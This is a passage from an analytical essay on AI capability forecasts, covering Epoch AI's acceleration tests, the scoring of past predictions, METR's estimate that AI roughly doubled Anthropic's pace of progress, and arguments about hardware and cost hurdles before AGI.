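Whether a model is ahead of trend also depends on which models it is compared with. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contained more agent and coding tasks. A reader replied that both estimates used Anthropic's data, and that one converted it to Epoch AI's scale so the model could be compared with other companies' models. If the reader was right, Anthropic had moved ahead of its own trend but had only caught up with the industry's.

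In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index and an index of results on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure it compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted the curves to early data only and checked their predictions for the next six months. It then moved the cutoff forward by one data point and repeated the test.

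This test used the logarithms of METR's time horizons, so a straight line meant exponential growth, and acceleration meant that the doubling time was getting shorter.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models that reason before they answer and one for those that don't. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI doesn't attribute all of this to reasoning, because companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer around the same time.

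Several other curves predicted nearly as well but imply very different things for AGI. Two straight lines would mean that AI progress sped up once and then held a steady pace, while a hyperbola would mean that it will keep speeding up. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) fits the straight lines better, because it is no shorter than the 89 days METR measured for 2024 and 2025. That comparison is rough, though, because the new tasks are different.

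Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the data best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on that setup. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration. Still, the three measures that accelerated draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

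### The forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026 Todd scored about 18 months of predictions, including his own and those of other members of the LEAP panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
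| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, awaiting formal validation |
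| Output and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than average for the panel but still much too low. His forecast for the 80% horizon, six hours by the end of 2026, was more accurate.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will soon be guessing far too low.

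The timing of the review slightly exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. By April, AI may already have passed a forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low, but a forecast that was too high can't be proven wrong until the end of December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year, for example, may still prove too high. But a few months can't explain the FrontierMath result, which came more than three years earlier than forecast.

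Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The AI researchers whose median forecast was 2054 gave their answers in December 2024. 21 months later, AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years, but 2054 looks far too late even without it, because AI had solved hundreds of other important problems by October.

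Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem as famous as this by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who correctly predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had come out, she thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. November's figure of about a working week, or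 roughly 40 hours, is well above her January median but well below her revised guess. The comparison is imprecise because METR had changed its tasks by then and the year wasn't over.

### How AI 2027 scored

*AI 2027* is a useful check because it set out a fast scenario with specific numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of progress on each measure with the scenario's. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year's progress in the scenario would take about a year and a half. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. Todd, citing the AI Futures Project's August update, puts it at 70–90%.

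The average hides some big differences:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October, while the scenario had companies reaching that level in June.
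- METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of the path that the project's 2025 model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph it published, which contained an error.
- The speedup of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

The result also depends on how the graders average. They grouped related predictions into categories and got 58–66%. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, although they consider this a worse measure. They were grading their own predictions, but they published each one and its outcome in a spreadsheet, so others can check.

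Progress at 65–90% of the pace of *AI 2027* is still very fast, because the scenario was deliberately fast and most other forecasters expected much less progress. Revenue has since exceeded the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also calculated what 65% would mean for the rest of the scenario. The step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed within 2027, would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the dates became mid-2028 to mid-2030. The calculation assumes that this step will happen, which predictions about 2025 cannot test.

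### The forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known predictions overestimated how fast AI would progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent claims about AI, had settled five of its eleven forecasts by September 2026, and only one of the five had come true. That was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard that year with 35 points out of 42.

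One of the four misses was the prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Agents that could book a trip or order food did appear that year, but few people used them. *AI 2027* had come close to predicting this, describing the agents of 2025 as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Altman was less wrong about programming. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

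Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in early 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within months. The ledger lists this as a miss. In a securities filing in October 2026, covered by the news site Infobae, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. So the prediction came true at Anthropic about a year late, but this doesn't establish that it has come true for programmers in general, because Anthropic builds coding tools and has every reason to use them. The delay fits Todd's rule of thumb that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to eighteen.

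Another miss in the ledger is Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The remaining miss is from 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and there is still a shortage. But the ledger's grade for Hinton was based on whether AI had displaced radiologists, while his prediction was partly about how well AI would read scans. AI could read scans better than radiologists without displacing them.

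A score of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters as a group, because the site deliberately picks the loudest claims. More careful people have also considered faster progress than what happened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, perhaps with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours by METR's measure at the time, and AI passed eight hours the following February. Respondents to the survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81%.

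Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on the wider economy. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of it would carry on much as normal for a while, and so far AI has had no large effect on national output or employment. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July is a large sum for two young companies, but only about a thousandth of world output.

Overall, people have tended to underestimate how well AI can solve well-defined problems and to expect it to take over jobs sooner than it does. Revenue only partly fits this pattern, because customers paid for AI much sooner than superforecasters expected. It must therefore be useful to them, even if it mostly assists their employees instead of replacing them.

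### Does beating forecasts mean that AGI is near?

Someone who expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath and saw it score 94% should conclude that AI improved at hard mathematics much faster than they thought. Whether they should also expect AGI soon depends on how surprising the result would be if AGI were still far away.

Suppose they had given AGI by 2030 a 20% chance. They think AI would beat most benchmark forecasts with 90% probability if AGI were that close, and with 50% probability if it weren't, because companies train their models hard for exactly these kinds of problems. Their new estimate should be:

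(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 0.31

The evidence raises their estimate from 20% to 31%. If they had thought AI had only a 20% chance of beating the forecasts if AGI were far away, their estimate would rise to 53%. So two people can agree on every result in Todd's table and still draw very different conclusions about AGI.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that at least one of three things must be true: the benchmarks will reach their ceiling without AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s. Its best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the computing budget and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly. By November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown, and the time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, but a year of the forecast period remains.

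METR's November update offers better evidence that the benchmarks leave something out, because it included open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR has too few tasks of this kind for anyone to fit a trend yet and predict when AI will catch up.

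Other tests have had similar results. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests. In the trials described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) finds far shorter time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google than METR's trend suggests.

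In mathematics, however, benchmark scores turned out to be a good guide to later results, which should trouble sceptics about benchmarks. Within a year of scoring above 40% on FrontierMath, AI was solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, though Todd had reasonably doubted whether high scores would lead to original results. It is unclear how much the benchmark's reliability depended on the fact that a proof can be checked step by step, which isn't true of a business strategy or a choice of research direction.

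People also disagree about how long a time horizon AGI would require. Cotra suggests that very long projects may just be collections of shorter ones. A team can divide a month's work into pieces and write down how they fit together, although one person has to debug a failing test alone. If every long project can be divided this way, AIs that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some of them assigning work to the rest. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough for workers who don't understand the whole might itself take two months.

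A reader of Todd's article similarly objected that a junior programmer who gets good at tasks lasting several weeks doesn't automatically become as good as a senior one at planning a large system over several years. This seems right for people, who can take years to develop that judgement. But AIs may need less of it, because they can write far more documentation and track a project much more closely than any human team would.

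The forecasting errors are a reason to trust late AGI dates less. Researchers who seem to have been wrong by almost three decades about mathematics may also be wrong about when machines will outperform people at every task, and their mistakes about capabilities have mostly been on the slow side. But these errors don't show that the earliest dates are right. Forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028 assume that progress will exceed the present trend because AI will increasingly speed up its own development. There is already some evidence of this. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

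## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

The best public evidence comes from METR, which concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If so, AI has probably made Anthropic's researchers several times more productive, and the earliest AGI forecasts become much easier to defend. But the public can't see most of METR's evidence, and extra computing power may explain some of the speedup.

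### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but didn't pay them. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

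The main public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but this covers only well-specified tasks.

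Other reasonable ways of analysing the same index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending partly on whether they count unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if progress afterwards also ran at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The distinction matters for forecasts because, unlike a single jump, a faster rate adds to progress every month.

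METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers, and the estimate fell to 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that some of the recent rise was only catching up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The lower figure deserves more attention than it has received, because a company that is catching up with its rivals can improve much faster than before without speeding up the whole field.

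METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and thinks factors other than AI helped in late 2025. The speedup comes mainly from people working with AI, because AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

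Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the disagreement.

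An episode from August shows why outside access was still useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

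Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, plausibly due to AI, as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold.

The result surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

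### Why doubling progress takes far more than double the research effort

A doubling of overall progress would imply that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) derives the size of this speedup in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra's argument starts from the fact that researchers control only part of AI progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and AI research improves only software efficiency. Suppose effective compute used to double three times a year, once from bigger training runs and twice from better software. For progress to be twice as fast, it must double six times a year. Bigger training runs still supply one doubling, so software must supply five, 2.5 times as many as before. If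 training runs and software had contributed equally, software progress would have to triple. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The starting proportions are uncertain, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may also come from better data. Some software gains depend on larger training runs, so the two factors are not really separate, which makes Cotra's first step less reliable.

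Next she considers how researchers produce better software. They need to test their ideas, and tests use chips. A common way to model this is:

software progress = labour^a × research compute^(1 − a)

Labour and research compute here are multiples of what the company had before, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much labour matters. Cotra treats the two as equally important, so a is 0.5. If AI makes researchers four times as productive but they have no extra chips for experiments, software progress only doubles, because 4^0.5 = 2. For software progress to become 2 to 3 times as fast under the same conditions, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.

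Greenblatt uses nearly the same model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. He assumes that software used to supply two-thirds of progress. With those numbers, a fourfold labour uplift speeds up software progress about 2.15 times and overall progress 1.75 times:

(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

He also finds labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and the choice matters a lot. The table shows the labour uplift needed under his assumption about software's share, if research compute grows no faster than usual.

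| Labour exponent | Uplift needed for 1.7 times the overall progress | Uplift needed for 2 times the overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 21 |

Anthropic has used a much more demanding conversion from productivity to overall progress. In April 2026 it reported a productivity uplift of about four times and said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40 times. That would require a labour exponent of about 0.25 in Greenblatt's formula. He was very sceptical, and suggested that Anthropic's survey might mostly reflect respondents' general impressions.

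Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Hiring and growing compute used to make up for this. When progress speeds up, the easy ideas run out sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about the old rate. AI therefore has to supply more and more labour to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift at Anthropic may need to be around tenfold after several months, though she calls the number very uncertain.

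A tenfold uplift in this sense is extreme. Each researcher gets as much done in one day as they otherwise would in ten, including the thinking and the meetings. Having nine assistants would not be equivalent, because they would need instructions and would get in one another's way. Greenblatt calls this kind of speedup serial labour acceleration and warns that people often confuse it with weaker claims, such as that today's tasks would take ten times as long without AI.

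### Do researchers really work that much faster?

Cotra notes that ten is close to the informal estimate of Anthropic's employees, about twelve. This is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Anthropic's surveys have had other problems. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Staff reported a fourfold uplift in the April survey, but Greenblatt afterwards guessed that the figure was about 1.55 times. He thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would give estimates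 closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The answer also depends on how the question is worded. In a METR (2026) survey about AI use, people reported a median speedup of three times, but a median increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Both can be true, because someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of three days has saved a lot of time on something they might never have built without it.

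The AI Futures Project trusts the change in employees' estimates more than their level. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic employees' estimates of their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If they exaggerated equally both times, the rapid growth is still real. But the exaggeration could have grown, especially at a company where everyone was hearing how good the new model was.

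Code output can be measured without relying on people's opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate the true gain.

He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. A formula like the one above, with code and other work as the two inputs, then gives an uplift of:

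8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The uplift stays close to 2.8 whether code and other work are hard or easy to substitute for each other. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in code would mean that AI had made coding more than 20 times faster and freed up a lot of time for thinking. If code can largely replace the other work, researchers would spend most of the day coding, and a speedup of about five times would be enough to produce the same amount of code.

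The quality of the code matters more. AI may speed up low-stakes code much more than important code, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write needlessly long programs. If its code is 1.83 times as long as necessary, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the uplift falls to about two. His central estimate is 2.5, and he thinks AI help with other kinds of work could push it higher.

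In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, well below a doubling. But Kwa's data stop in the spring, and Anthropic has released better models since.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so AI was partly rating its own work.

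That percentage is hard to convert into a speedup. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, people would finish everything in 74% of the time, a speedup of only 1.35 times. The true figure could be far higher, because people also use AI for work they lead themselves, or lower, if the tasks AI leads are less valuable. The percentage's growth from almost nothing in six months is more informative than the percentage itself.

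### How much of the credit belongs to research compute?

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiments get no more chips than they would have without the speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had every reason to give them more. Once researchers can write and run many more experiments, a chip used for research becomes more valuable. He uses Greenblatt's equation:

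software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive and Anthropic increases research compute by the same factor, software progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the increase and compute contributes 45%. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI itself and 36% for research compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

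METR's public conclusions don't rule this out. METR was confident about *training* compute, the chips that produce the final model, but Tadepalli is writing about the chips researchers use for experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck, but ideas and compute still were.

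The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is that he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and hasn't observed it. If Anthropic had to take chips for experiments from training or from paying customers, each extra batch would cost more than the last, and the company would have added fewer. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic reacted too slowly, arguing that leading companies constantly review how they divide their chips. Both replies seem reasonable, but figures for Anthropic's research compute over the past year would be much better evidence than either.

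How much of the effect is "due to AI" also depends on what that phrase means. Anthropic would have had little use for the extra chips if AI hadn't given researchers more experiments to run, so METR could fairly have credited AI with the whole effect.

The distinction still affects forecasts. If research compute grew in step with labour, overall progress could double with an uplift of 2 to 3 times instead of 4 to 9. The lower range matches Kwa's estimate from code. I find this reading more natural because it doesn't require researchers to have become ten times as productive within a few months of a careful estimate of 1.55. A speedup that relied on more compute would also be harder to extend, because a company can copy software for free but has a limited number of chips to move into research.

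### How the AI Futures Project turned the speedup into dates

Lifland and colleagues concluded that METR's findings imply AI is speeding up its own development by a factor of 1.7. Arithmetic gives about the same answer. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November 2026. *AI 2027* placed it five months later.

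Replacing METR's 80% with Tadepalli's 44% in the same calculation gives a speedup of about 1.4. Keeping the 80% but using the all-developer estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.9 gives about 1.3. Either result would have been much less surprising.

The group's methods mostly extend a trend until it reaches a milestone. Its August forecast for an Automated Coder, for example, subtracts one from the factor by which AI speeds up coding and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If the present speedup were 4, as Anthropic's staff had reported, it would arrive about eight months sooner.

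For the November update, the group applied several methods to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | What it extends | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and learning from experiments | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace but doesn't speed up again |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 | Exponential growth, and self-reports that track real uplift |
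| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The remaining tasks give way as steadily as the earlier ones |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 | The effect of each point keeps growing in a straight line |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | The feedback from better AI to faster research | Some time in 2027 | Software alone can sustain runaway progress |
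| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match the 1.7-times speedup | February 2027 | The structure of the model is right |

The research taste method starts from an estimate of AI's current skill at deciding what to try, and extends it linearly at the recent pace of progress. It gives two dates because the forecasters ran it with and without uncertainty about its parameters. The forecast doesn't require automation to speed up progress further, because the recent pace is already well above the historical one.

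The result depends heavily on the starting level, which is hard to measure. Kwa quotes Anthropic as saying in April 2026 that the speedup from AI was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. If that is still true, research taste may be improving more slowly than overall progress, and the straight-line projection would put the milestone too early.

**Labour uplift and automation.** Both methods use figures from Anthropic, with the weaknesses described above. A straight line through Anthropic's two estimates of AI-led research, from under 1% in February to 26% in August, would reach 100% in early 2028. Todd, whose extrapolation Mowshowitz quotes, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and finds nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The trend is most likely to break on the last tasks, because companies automate the easiest work first.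 But neither method includes how much automation itself would speed up research, so their dates could also be too late.

The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, with different values for unknowns such as how much research compute matters. The forecasters kept only the futures in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Out of 10,000 futures from Kokotajlo's August version, fewer than 400 would have reached that speedup. In the median remaining future, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027. The date is so early partly because AI in these futures had usually matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

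Filtering is a sensible way to learn from surprising evidence, but it can't fix other errors in the model. A model that gave an event less than a 4% chance may have left something out, and the few futures that match the event may do so for the wrong reasons. The result also depends on what the forecasters filter on. When they added a requirement that the speedup be 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates became later, because the speedup grew more slowly in the remaining futures. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but could not reach a strong conclusion.

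Every method gives a date between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the new evidence comes from one company over about a year. If METR's figure of 1.9 is too high, or if much of the acceleration came from catching up with competitors, several of these dates would move later together. I would put more weight on the research-taste method than on the filtered model because the research-taste method, which still gives 2027, assumes only that the recent pace continues.

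### Will the speedup keep growing?

The most dramatic forecasts depend on progress accelerating as better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes how sharply experts disagree about whether the process would sustain itself or run into a limit, such as harder research problems or too little compute.

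The disagreement is over whether AI increases research capacity faster than further improvements get harder to find. Suppose it takes six months to double software efficiency. The better AI that results doubles the amount of research the company can do each month, but the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research because the easy ideas have gone. That doubling takes 4.5 months, the one after it takes about 3.4, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 7.5 months and the third more than nine, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the research.

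Nobody has measured these numbers well enough to say which case applies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for obstacles at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details. According to Barlark, Tadepalli explains the finding by saying that Anthropic can assign more compute to research. If that is right, the finding holds only as long as Anthropic has more compute to assign.

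Training also takes time, however quickly researchers work. A company that discovers a better method has to train a model with it before that model can help with the next discovery. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

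## Why might agents, hardware and lower costs have to come first?

People who forecast AGI in 2027 treat it mainly as a research problem that AI is helping to solve. Many who expect it much later accept the evidence about research but think AGI needs more than a brilliant model. The model also needs a dependable agent platform so that it can operate other software, notice its own mistakes and deliver finished work. Running millions of copies takes chips and electricity, and chip factories and power stations take years to build however clever the model is. Employers also won't pay for an AI if a person does the same work for less. Problems with the platform, the chips, the electricity supply or the cost can each delay AGI.

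The argument that agents, hardware and lower costs must come first is strong because it doesn't depend on doubts about how intelligent AI will become. Someone can accept all of AI's results in mathematics and METR's doubling times and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

### Before what, exactly?

People who say that cheaper AI or more hardware must "come first" may mean that AGI can't be built without it, that people can't use AGI widely without it, or that a system doesn't count as AGI without it.

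Suppose that in 2028 a company finishes a system that can do any desk job as well as a good professional. Each copy uses $300 worth of computing an hour, and the company has enough chips for 5,000 copies. Nearly everyone would be unable to use the system because of its cost and the shortage of chips, even though neither prevented the company from building it. Whether it is AGI depends on the definition. Price doesn't matter under a purely cognitive definition. The LEAP panel's definition lets a system cost up to five times as much as a person, so this one would fall short in any occupation that pays less than $60 an hour.

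| Hurdle | To build AGI | To use it widely | To deserve the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | Matters if researchers need working agents to train or improve the model | Must connect to each employer's systems and work reliably | Matters if the definition requires whole jobs |
| Hardware | Enough for training and experiments | Enough to run millions of copies | TED-AI must do any tenth of US remote jobs on half the country's AI compute |
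| Running cost | Low enough for one company's budget | Low enough to compete with wages | LEAP's limit is five times the human cost |

People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. A long queue of customers waiting for chips shows that hardware limits the use of AI, but the company served first may have all the chips it needs to train a better model. A shortage delays the building of AGI only if it slows research or training. If a definition of AGI includes a price limit, that limit can move the date of "AGI" by years without changing what any machine can do. The argument that agents, hardware and lower costs must come first is most convincing as a claim about wide use.

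### Ten steps to less than 1%

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made the argument most explicitly in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry to a forecasting contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the arrival of AGI into ten steps, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the probabilities.

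| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail AGI | 70% | 0.74% |
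| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

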